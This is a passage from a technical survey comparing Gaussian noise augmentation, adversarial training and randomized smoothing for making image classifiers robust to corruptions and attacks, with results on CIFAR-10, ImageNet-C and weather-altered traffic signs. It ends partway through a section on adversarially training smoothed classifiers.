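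The ranking also depends on the summary measure. In the repeat, adversarial training had the lowest clean accuracy, 87.3% against 93.7% for noise training and 96.3% for ordinary training. But its accuracy fell the least on corrupted images, by about 6 points, against 11 for noise training and 19 for ordinary training. Another common score divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. By that score, adversarial training was 8% worse than ordinary training and noise training was 2% better.

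Adversarial training and Gaussian noise both reduce accuracy on images altered by fog or contrast changes, and the loss grows with severity. At the most severe level of contrast change, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with noise at σ = 0.1. For fog, the figures were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%.

Yin and colleagues explain this by splitting pictures into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Natural pictures have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies. A network can therefore cope with noise by relying less on high frequencies and more on low ones, which fog and changes in contrast disturb. To test this, they added perturbations of one frequency at a time, all with the same L2 norm. The ordinary network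 was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks were much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest.

The frequency account is incomplete, because matching the average frequencies of a corruption is evidently not enough to prepare a network for it. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

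### ImageNet and the effect of compression

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues could compare noise only with ordinary training, because nobody had released an ImageNet network that was robust to PGD. They trained an Inception v3 network on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.4. Its average accuracy over 11 corruptions was 52.6%, against 45.0% for the ordinary network. Without shot and impulse noise, the gain shrinks from 7.6 points to about 3. Noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast, the same two weaknesses as on CIFAR-10.

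These figures come from corruptions that the software applied in memory just before the test. The published ImageNet-C pictures are JPEG files, and compressing a corrupted picture changes it slightly once more. On the published files the averages were 42.7% with noise training and 38.8% without. The effect on Gaussian noise itself was far larger:

| Gaussian noise test | Ordinary | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
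|---|---|---|
| Applied in memory | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Published JPEG files | 36.6% | 40.3% |

JPEG compression cut the benefit of noise training from 27 points to under 4. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference between the compressed and uncompressed pictures. The network had apparently adapted to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression destroys that independence. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed. Results on ImageNet-C are comparable only if both networks were tested on the same version.

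### Why large noise helps against attacks and small noise does not

Noise training also improved robustness to 100-step PGD attacks, though less than adversarial training did. Ford and colleagues call the improvement moderate, but even that seems to conflict with the noise controls from 2014 and 2016, which gave almost no protection.

The size of the noise explains much of the difference. When σ is drawn between 0 and 0.1, the noise has an average L2 length of 2.8 and a typical maximum of 5.5, while a perturbation within the standard CIFAR-10 budget has a length of at most 1.74. When the upper limit of σ is 0.4, the average and typical maximum rise to 11 and 22, or about 6 and 13 times the longest perturbation the budget allows.

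In the half-space formula, the distance to the boundary is proportional to σ for a given error rate. Ford and colleagues trained for 200 passes, so the network trained on about 200 noisy copies of each picture, and errors much rarer than 1 in 200 would seldom occur during training. An error rate of 1 in 200 corresponds to a distance of 2.58σ. This is only 0.08 for noise that matches the budget in L2 length (σ = 8/255), 0.26 for σ = 0.1, and 1.03 for σ = 0.4. These are rough estimates, because σ varied during training and what a network learns from one picture also affects how it classifies others. But they show why small noise leaves the boundary within easy reach of an attacker, and why even large noise may not push it out to 1.74, the L2 length of the budget.

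A more recent experiment confirms that training with noise the same size as the attack does not make a network robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise that changed each pixel value by at most about 0.03, close to the usual limit for adversarial changes. Under a 20-step PGD attack, this network was 0.05% accurate, while a PGD-trained network was 49.46% accurate. On clean images, the noise-trained network was 94.2% accurate and the PGD-trained network 83.8%.

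Zhang and colleagues also tested both networks in random noise, and the PGD-trained network again did better. In uniform noise of up to 0.12, four times the size used in training, it kept 94.9% of its correct answers, while the noise-trained network kept 70.5%. They conclude that adversarial training also makes a network robust to random noise, but that training on noise does not protect it against attacks.

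That conclusion rests on a score that counts only pictures a network already classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for all test pictures. By this measure, PGD training still leads in noise of up to 0.12, with about 80% against 66%, but trails in noise of up to 0.03, with about 84% against 93%. Someone who expects only mild random noise would do better with noise training or even ordinary training.

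The objectives of noise training and adversarial training may also be more similar than their formulas suggest. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) derive a lower bound on accuracy under random perturbations and show that maximizing this bound amounts to a form of adversarial training that gives less weight to the most extreme examples.

Another limit on noise training is overfitting. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.15 was 99.9% accurate on noisy training pictures and 77.5% on noisy test pictures. The gap widens with the noise:

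| σ in training and testing | Noisy training pictures | Noisy test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

The network overfitted to the fixed set of 50,000 original pictures, even though the noise was new in every batch and so could not have been memorized. Adversarial training has the same weakness. In *PRBench*, the PGD-trained network was 25 points more accurate under attack on training pictures than on test pictures.

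A network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 still had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000 on about 40% of test pictures when tested with the same level of noise. By the half-space formula, each of these pictures has an error within a distance of 0.31, less than a fifth of the length of the longest perturbation in the standard budget.

### Accuracy in noise as a check on defences

If a defence really moves errors farther from clean pictures, and the decision boundary is roughly flat, then accuracy on noisy pictures should rise too. Ford and colleagues therefore propose this accuracy as a test for new defences. Gradient masking cannot distort the test, because it needs only forward passes and no gradients. Measuring adversarial robustness exactly, by contrast, is computationally intractable for large networks.

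They tried the test on several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, removing noise from the input, and randomly resizing the picture. Other researchers had already shown that these defences relied on gradient masking. None of the defences improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. If the designers had run this simple test, they would have had reason to doubt their results before anyone built a stronger attack.

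The test can mislead in both directions. Noise-trained networks pass it easily but are only moderately protected against attacks. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD is robust to small L∞ changes, yet it fails the test. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. With "pepper" noise on a fifth of the pixels, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. The adversarially trained network did better only when the digits were randomly warped, with 93.2% against 89.5%.

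Ford and colleagues trace this to a shortcut that MNIST allows. The network appears to have learned to round pixels to black or white, which works only against limited changes, whereas Gaussian noise is unbounded. With the threshold halfway between black and white and σ = 0.3, noise would push about one pixel in 20 across it, or some 37 pixels per digit. The rounding also makes the boundary far from flat, so the link between errors in noise and nearby errors no longer holds. On CIFAR-10, the network can't use this shortcut because most pixels are neither black nor white, and adversarial training did improve accuracy in noise.

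### Structured noise inside the network

All the noise so far treats every direction alike, and most directions are harmless. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, from June 2026, tests whether random noise works better when it is concentrated in the directions that matter. The experiments use Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and a network with three convolutional and three fully connected layers. The method works as follows:

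1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean and attacked versions of the training pictures through it and record how the outputs of one early layer differ.
3. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences, which describes how far each unit moves and which units move together.
4. Freeze the network up to that layer and retrain the later layers on clean pictures, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer's output.

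The experimenters ran two controls that kept the average variance the same but removed the structure. The "diagonal" control kept only the differences in noise size between units, and the "plain" control gave every unit independent noise of equal size. The comparison is well matched because only the direction of the noise changes. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.16, averaged over ten runs. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and Square is a random search that uses no gradient.

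| Attack | No noise | Plain | Diagonal | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16% | 35% | 39% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 13% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 8% | 33% |
| Square | 6% | 59% | 71% | 75% |

At this budget, structure in the noise clearly helped, most of all against the strongest attacks. At small budgets it helped less or not at all, and diagonal noise was often as good or better.

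Adversarial training was better still. At a budget of 0.1, a network trained with 80% PGD examples was 74% accurate under PGD, compared with 57% for the network with structured noise. This comparison is less even, because adversarial training adjusted every layer while the noise method left the early layers frozen. Gaussian noise on the input, with σ = 0.45, roughly matched structured noise at low and moderate budgets but fell behind at high ones. Noise with that σ has a typical length of 12.6, about four and a half times that of the longest perturbation at a budget of 0.1, so the useful input noise was again much larger than the attack.

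The input noise stayed on during testing, unlike in the Gaussian augmentation of Ford and colleagues, so gradient masking may have inflated the scores. Two of the usual signs of masking were absent, since many-step attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, and the gradient attacks lowered it more than Square did. An attack that averages the gradient over many noise draws would be a stricter test.

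It mattered surprisingly little whether the experimenters computed the covariance from adversarial examples or from images with plain Gaussian noise. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, the Gaussian version scored 69% and the adversarial version 72%. At 0.18, the Gaussian version did better, with 33% against 25%. Finding useful directions therefore did not require a search for adversarial examples. This is likely because the early layers amplify some directions much more than others, and random input noise is enough to reveal which.

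For other kinds of damage, the structure of the noise has to match the damage. Noise with a covariance from motion blur raised accuracy on strongly blurred pictures from 30% to 64%, while plain noise left it at 29%. A covariance from one kind of damage rarely helped with another, unless the two were similar, like Gaussian and impulse noise. In a smaller test with a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-10, structured noise also did better than plain noise at the best noise strength, at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. That test had only four runs per setting and no adversarially trained network for comparison.

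## Random against worst-case training for blur, weather and other natural damage

Fog and motion blur are not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so training on worst-case perturbations won't obviously help against them. In the CIFAR-10-C comparison by Ford and colleagues, noise training and adversarial training scored nearly the same. But the adversarially trained network used the attack budget of 8/255, and the best budget against bad weather may be quite different. Later experiments tuned the perturbation size for natural damage, and both methods' scores changed considerably.

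### Tuning the noise

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Evgenia Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, that was already accurate on clean ImageNet photographs. They continued training it with Gaussian noise, trying nine values of σ. Accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked at about σ = 0.5, half the range from black to white. Noise at this level would have a typical L2 length of 194 on an ImageNet picture, but clipping to the valid pixel range reduces it to about 135.

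The table gives average accuracy in percent on the published ImageNet-C files.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ drawn from five values up to 0.38 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 51.1 | 47.7 |
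| Adversarial noise, correlated neighbours | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 raised the overall average accuracy by about ten points. About six of those points came from the three noise categories, where accuracy rose from 27% to 58%. The rest came from a wide range of other categories, including defocus blur (39% to 47%), glass blur (27% to 38%) and pixelation (45% to 55%). Fog was the only category where accuracy fell, by about two points, while contrast and brightness hardly changed. Clean accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%.

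This is a better result than Ford and colleagues had with an Inception v3 network, where noise training added only 3.9 points on the same files. When Rusak and colleagues applied their recipe to Inception v3, it added 8.6 points. Unlike Ford and colleagues, they started from a trained network, kept half of each batch clean and used a single σ instead of a range. They found that training a ResNet-50 from scratch instead gave worse results. They picked σ by its score on ImageNet-C itself, which inflates the figures a little, but choosing among nine settings can't produce a ten-point gain.

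Shafahi and colleagues trained the table's adversarially trained ResNet-50 to resist attacks. It did worse than the ordinary network on 11 of the 15 corruptions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 6% on fog and from 39% to 8% on contrast, but rose by nine points on pixelation and four on glass blur. A larger adversarially trained network, with 152 layers, also lost ten points on average. Much of this reflects a general loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% on clean pictures, against 75.2% for the ordinary one in the same test, which is a larger drop than its average on corrupted pictures.

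### An adversary that chooses a noise distribution

If random noise helps and a picture-by-picture search hurts, a compromise is to search only among kinds of random noise. Rusak and colleagues call this adversarial noise training. It works as follows:

1. Feed random normal numbers to a small generator network, with about a thousand parameters, which turns them into noise. The generator treats every pixel separately and in the same way, so the noise is independent from pixel to pixel.
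2. Rescale the noise to a fixed L2 length of 135, the same as clipped Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, and add it to the pictures.
3. Adjust the generator to raise the classifier's average loss.
4. Adjust the classifier to lower its loss on batches that are 50% clean pictures, 30% pictures with noise from the current generator and 20% pictures with noise from earlier versions of it.
5. Keep alternating between steps 3 and 4, and replace the generator with a new, untrained one about three times per pass through the data.

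Written as a formula, with φ for the generator's parameters and p_φ for the noise distribution it produces, the noisy part of the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is inside the average over pictures, so each picture gets its own worst perturbation. Here the maximum is outside the average, and the generator never receives the picture, so it cannot align the noise with that picture's gradient. It can only change the shape of the noise distribution, for example by producing rare large changes instead of frequent small ones.

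Even this restricted search finds much more harmful noise. The median length of noise needed to make the ordinary network fail was 39 for both Gaussian and uniform noise, but only 16 for noise from a trained generator. Gaussian training raised that 16 to 32, and adversarial noise training raised it to 95, even against new generators trained to defeat the finished network.

The advantage of adversarial noise over random noise nearly disappears on natural damage. Adversarial noise training beat tuned Gaussian noise by 1.7 points on all corruptions and by 0.6 when the noise categories were excluded. Details of the procedure mattered about as much as the adversary did. Without the noise from earlier generators in step 4, adversarial noise training scored 48.9% on all corruptions and 46.5% without the noise categories, slightly below Gaussian noise on both. On a corrupted version of MNIST, Gaussian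 and adversarial noise tied at 92.4%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary training and 75.6% for PGD training.

Rusak and colleagues also let the generator correlate the noise of neighbouring pixels, which produces small blotches instead of single specks. This raised accuracy on snow from 36% to 39%, presumably because the blotches look a little like snowflakes, but did not improve the overall average.

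Training with Gaussian or adversarial noise does not defend a network against attacks. With an L∞ budget of only 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, accuracy under attack was 18% for the ordinary network, 28% with Gaussian noise, 29% with adversarial noise and 59% with adversarial training.

### A smaller budget for adversarial training

The poor scores of adversarial training so far come from networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead tuned the perturbation budget for corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, an 18-layer network scored 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7% at 1/255. A large budget lowers accuracy on clean pictures, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted ones.

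They tuned every method in the same way, on the test corruptions, and checked that tuning on separate corruptions led to the same choices. The best L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1. A single gradient step was enough for such small budgets, so training time rose only from 0.8 to 1.3 hours. The table also covers ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100-C |
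|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on all pictures | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of them | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

A well-chosen budget therefore nearly closes the gap on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet-100, where adversarial training adds less than a point. The comparison favours noise training because three of the 15 corruptions resemble the noise it uses. Its average lead of 6.8 points could come entirely from those three if it were 34 points better on them, and the full ImageNet results above show a gain of 31 points on noise corruptions. On the other 12, the two methods may be much closer than the last column suggests.

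Adversarial training with the small L2 budget improved the averages for blur, noise, weather and digital damage, whereas adding noise to all pictures lowered the averages for weather and digital damage. Fog and contrast were again exceptions, as both methods worsened the results for them. The best L2 budget also differed between corruptions, at 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

Surprisingly, adversarial training helps even when the adversary can move a picture by only 0.1, while corruptions move a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.4 to 13 on average, depending on their type and severity. Kireev and colleagues tested one simple explanation, that small perturbations help only by flattening the loss. They penalized the steepness of the loss directly, with a penalty much like the one Bishop's result suggests, and this helped far less than training with either random or adversarial perturbations.

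### Overfitting to one amount or type of noise

The two noise rows differ so much because a network can overfit to the amount of noise, which Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05 noise on every picture had its lowest loss at almost exactly that σ, and its loss was higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Noise with this σ has a length of about 2.77, so the training examples form a thin shell around each picture, with hardly any closer in. Adversarial training takes its maximum over every point within the budget, and adversarially trained networks showed no such dip in the loss.

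Keeping half of the pictures clean adds the centre of the shell formed by the noisy pictures to the training set. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy on corruptions by 4.5 points and allowed a larger σ of 0.1. On ImageNet-100, with noise on every picture, the best σ was 0.001, the smallest value tried, so anything more than a tiny amount of noise did harm. Even with half of the pictures clean, the loss had a local peak at σ = 0.2, about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

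Networks can overfit to the type of noise too. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for each kind of distortion, using ImageNet pictures sorted into 16 everyday categories. Each network became better than people at recognizing objects under its own distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to people.

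Networks trained on eight kinds of distortion still did poorly when tested on a kind left out of training, either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Their accuracy on the missing kind was 11% to 14%, compared with 6% for guessing and more than 70% for a specialized network.

This seems to contradict the ImageNet-C results, where Gaussian training raised accuracy on impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise from 24% to 57%. Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 experiments used far heavier distortions, such as salt-and-pepper noise that replaced up to 95% of the pixels. Rusak and colleagues also started with a trained network and kept half of the pictures clean. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but severity is a plausible cause, since a network trained mostly on severely distorted pictures may rely more on the particular statistics of the noise.

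### Comparisons with equal amounts of data

All the methods so far show the network new perturbations on every pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*, instead built fixed training sets of 50,000 pictures for a competition. Each set contains one altered copy of every CIFAR-10 training picture and no clean originals. Every set is used for the same number of passes with the same training settings. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer network on the competition's test pictures, which include pictures with 18 kinds of corruption, as well as adversarial examples made in advance against groups of other models.

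| Training set | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.07 | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 40% | 96.4% | 71.6% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 73.0% | 44.1% | 78.6% |

With the amount of data fixed, random noise was best for corruptions and PGD copies were best for adversarial examples. A wider network gave the same ranking in every column, but when trained on PGD copies it scored 59.9% on corrupted pictures, only slightly below the 61.1% from clean training. How much PGD copies lower the score on natural damage therefore depends heavily on the network.

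These sets do not test adversarial training proper, because Liu and colleagues made the adversarial copies only once, against a network trained on clean pictures. The competition did not allow changes to the training procedure. The FGSM result shows that this approach can work very badly. One possible reason is label leaking, which would make the network perform poorly on pictures without the FGSM pattern. The perturbations also differ in size, with the Gaussian noise more than twice as long as the FGSM perturbation. The test pictures seem unusually easy too, because the same network design reached only 95.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures in the experiments of Kireev and colleagues.

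*Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (Sun, Yeh and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with a closer control. The experiment added FGSM examples to the training of a speech recognizer and tested the recognizer on naturally degraded speech, with no attack. The recognizer's input is 440 numbers giving the strength of 40 frequency bands over 11 short stretches of sound. After each batch, the network trained on a second batch with the same labels and an FGSM perturbation of size 0.3. The control instead moved each number up or down by 0.3 at random.

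Both versions built on teacher-student training, in which a network given noisy speech learns partly from the outputs of another network given the clean recording. The table shows the percentage of words the recognizer got wrong on Aurora-4, a standard test with background noise and recordings from different microphones.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
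| Teacher-student only | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| With random perturbation | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |
| With FGSM | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |

Training with FGSM removed 12% of the errors, and training with random perturbation removed about 2%. Random perturbation helped only on the hardest recordings and made results slightly worse on the others. The two runs used the same number of examples and updates, and perturbations of exactly the same size, so the direction of the perturbation must explain most of the difference, and searching for the worst-case direction did help against natural damage here.

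Random perturbation may still help with speech. Sun and colleagues chose the size of 0.3 because it worked best for FGSM, and the random control had to use the same size. They did not try larger random changes, which work better on pictures. On noisy recordings from buses, cafés and streets, FGSM lowered the error from 30.6% to 28.8%, but that test had no random control.

### Random and worst-case weather from the same model

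Random noise and adversarial perturbations differ in kind as well as in how the trainer selects them, and neither looks much like rain. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, separated the two factors. They used a generative model that turns a clean picture x and a list of numbers z into a picture G(x, z) of the same scene in bad weather. Changing z changes the weather, for example the texture of the snow. All three of their main methods train on a clean picture and one weathered copy of it, and differ only in how they choose z:

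- The random method draws one z.
- The worst-of-ten method draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- The adversarial method runs ten steps of PGD on z, within a limit on the severity of the weather.

A small network learned to recognize 14 types of traffic sign from 19,610 clear pictures, each 32 × 32 pixels, and copies of them with weather effects added. It was then tested on snow and rain at five levels of severity. The following accuracies are averages over five training runs, with severity at its highest level in both training and testing.

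| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Random weather | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial weather | 75.8% | 62.8% |

The worst-case search made no difference in snow but added 3.6 points in rain. Picking the worst of ten random draws gave almost none of that gain. Ordinary training reached 57.9% in rain and less than 70% in snow. Adversarial training on the pixels, with a budget of 8/255, did worse than ordinary training in rain, at 54.0%. Given the CIFAR-10 results, a smaller budget might have done better.

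The advantage over ordinary training is not very surprising, because such generative models learn from pictures of bad weather that are missing from the ordinary network's training data. The comparison among the three methods is fairer, since all three use the same generative model.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a network gives to its answers and the share of them that are right. In severe snow, it was about 20% for all three methods that used the weather model and above 30% for ordinary training, so the weather model made the networks less overconfident. Kireev and colleagues also found better calibration on CIFAR-10-C, where the error fell from 16.6% to 10.5% with L2 adversarial training and to 9.1% with noise on half of the pictures.

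The random method needs one run of the weather model per picture, while the others need about ten, and the adversarial method must also compute gradients through the model each time. In the measurements, adversarial weather took the longest to train, followed by worst-of-ten and then random weather. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random weather where compute is limited, because it did not do significantly worse in three of four statistical tests. The exception was accuracy in rain, where the best adversarial version scored 70.2% and the best random version 66.1%. With only five runs per method, the evidence is weak either way. The rain difference has a p-value of 0.016, which would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests, and its 95% interval runs from 1 to 7 points.

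Both of these best versions had trained on mild rain, at severity 2 instead of 5. The milder setting raised accuracy in the heaviest rain by about seven points with both random and adversarial weather, more than the adversarial search added at either setting. In snow, however, training on severe weather raised accuracy by two to three points for some methods.

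## Gaussian noise with a guarantee through randomized smoothing

Every accuracy under attack reported so far depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack might lower it. Randomized smoothing instead comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain L2 length can change the classifier's prediction. The method uses Gaussian noise both in training and whenever the classifier makes a prediction.

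### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with a network f trained by Gaussian augmentation, which they call the base classifier. To classify a picture x, they run many noisy copies of it through f and return the most common answer. In the ideal case of infinitely many copies, the smoothed classifier g is

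$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I).$$

Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it returns the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier returns "frog" on 99% of the noisy copies and "bird" on the other 1%. Φ⁻¹ is 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01, so R = 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58. The radius is proportional to σ but grows slowly with pA. With σ still at 0.25 and the runner-up class returned on all the remaining copies, the radius is 0.32 when pA is 90% and 0.77 when pA is 99.9%.

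The proof works by finding the worst possible base classifier. An attacker who moves the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This does the most harm if f errs at the points where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. For two normal distributions of equal width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore has flat boundaries at right angles to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best possible hypothesis test, makes this step exact.) A shift of length r then leaves the top class with a probability of at least

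$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the runner-up with at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The two are equal when r = R, so the top class stays ahead for any smaller shift.

With two classes, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(pA), which has the same form as Ford and colleagues' half-space formula. They had to assume a roughly flat boundary to estimate the distance to the nearest error. In randomized smoothing, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula holds for any network. But the guarantee covers only the majority vote, so the base classifier may still fail on a much smaller perturbation.

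*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most r/σ when the picture moves by r. The gap between the Φ⁻¹ values of the top two classes therefore shrinks by at most 2r/σ, which gives the same R.

R is the largest radius provable from pA, pB and σ alone, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same probabilities and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond R. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate. For example, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version predicts the same class everywhere, yet its certified radius at one point is as close to zero as they like. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

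### Estimating the vote, and what it costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit for pA that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

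The third step caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower limit for pA is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Using more copies raises this cap very slowly.

Certifying one picture on a single graphics processor took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures takes about 42 hours. Predicting without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. Using 10,000 copies raised accuracy to 69% and reduced abstentions to 1%. An attacker can also use a perturbation slightly shorter than R to bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier often abstains.

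A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius r. This is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The column for r = 0 is clean accuracy.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
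| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 this limit is 0.95, so no picture can have a certified radius of 1.0. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.00. The best certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0.

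### Noise in training and noise at test time

The proof makes no assumption about how the base classifier was trained, so the guarantee comes entirely from the noise at test time. But the vote may only measure robustness that the base classifier already had. This is true of a two-class linear classifier, for which Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing changes no prediction at any σ and that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

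Training a deep network with noise makes pA large. A picture with noise at moderate σ is unlike anything in a clean training set, so a network trained without noise can't be expected to classify it correctly. Cohen and colleagues also show that minimizing cross-entropy on noisy copies approximately maximizes the probability of the correct class under noise, on which the certificate depends.

They held the test-time σ at 0.50 and varied the σ used in training. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two differed, and training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much. This agrees with the σ-overfitting that Kireev and colleagues found.

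Salman and colleagues also trained a base classifier on ordinary PGD examples without noise and then smoothed it. Its certified accuracy was noticeably lower at every radius than that of a classifier trained with noise and an attack on the vote. Adversarial training without noise evidently does not prepare the base classifier well for the heavy noise in the vote.

Without noise at test time, the method reduces to Gaussian augmentation, which has no certificate.

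### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

If training with Gaussian noise is enough for robustness, searching for adversarial examples should add little to it. Salman and colleagues tested this with a method called SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier during training:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each picture, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Add them to the picture and average the network's probability for the correct class over the m noisy copies.
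3. Move the picture a small step in the direction that lowers this average, within an L2 budget ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to ten times with the same noise vectors.
5. Add the same noise vectors to the finished adversarial example and train on the m results.

The attack maximizes the negative logarithm of the average probability:

$$-\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F(x'+\eta)_y\big],$$

where x′ is the attacked picture and F(·)_y is the network's probability for the correct class y. Cohen and colleagues had earlier averaged the loss of each noisy copy instead, and their attack was not effective. A few copies with an enormous loss can dominate such an average, although each copy has only one vote.

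Salman and colleagues used the same network designs and certificate as the earlier experiments. Their figures for Gaussian training differ from the originals by a point or two. The table gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at each radius.

| L2 radius | Gaussian noise | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
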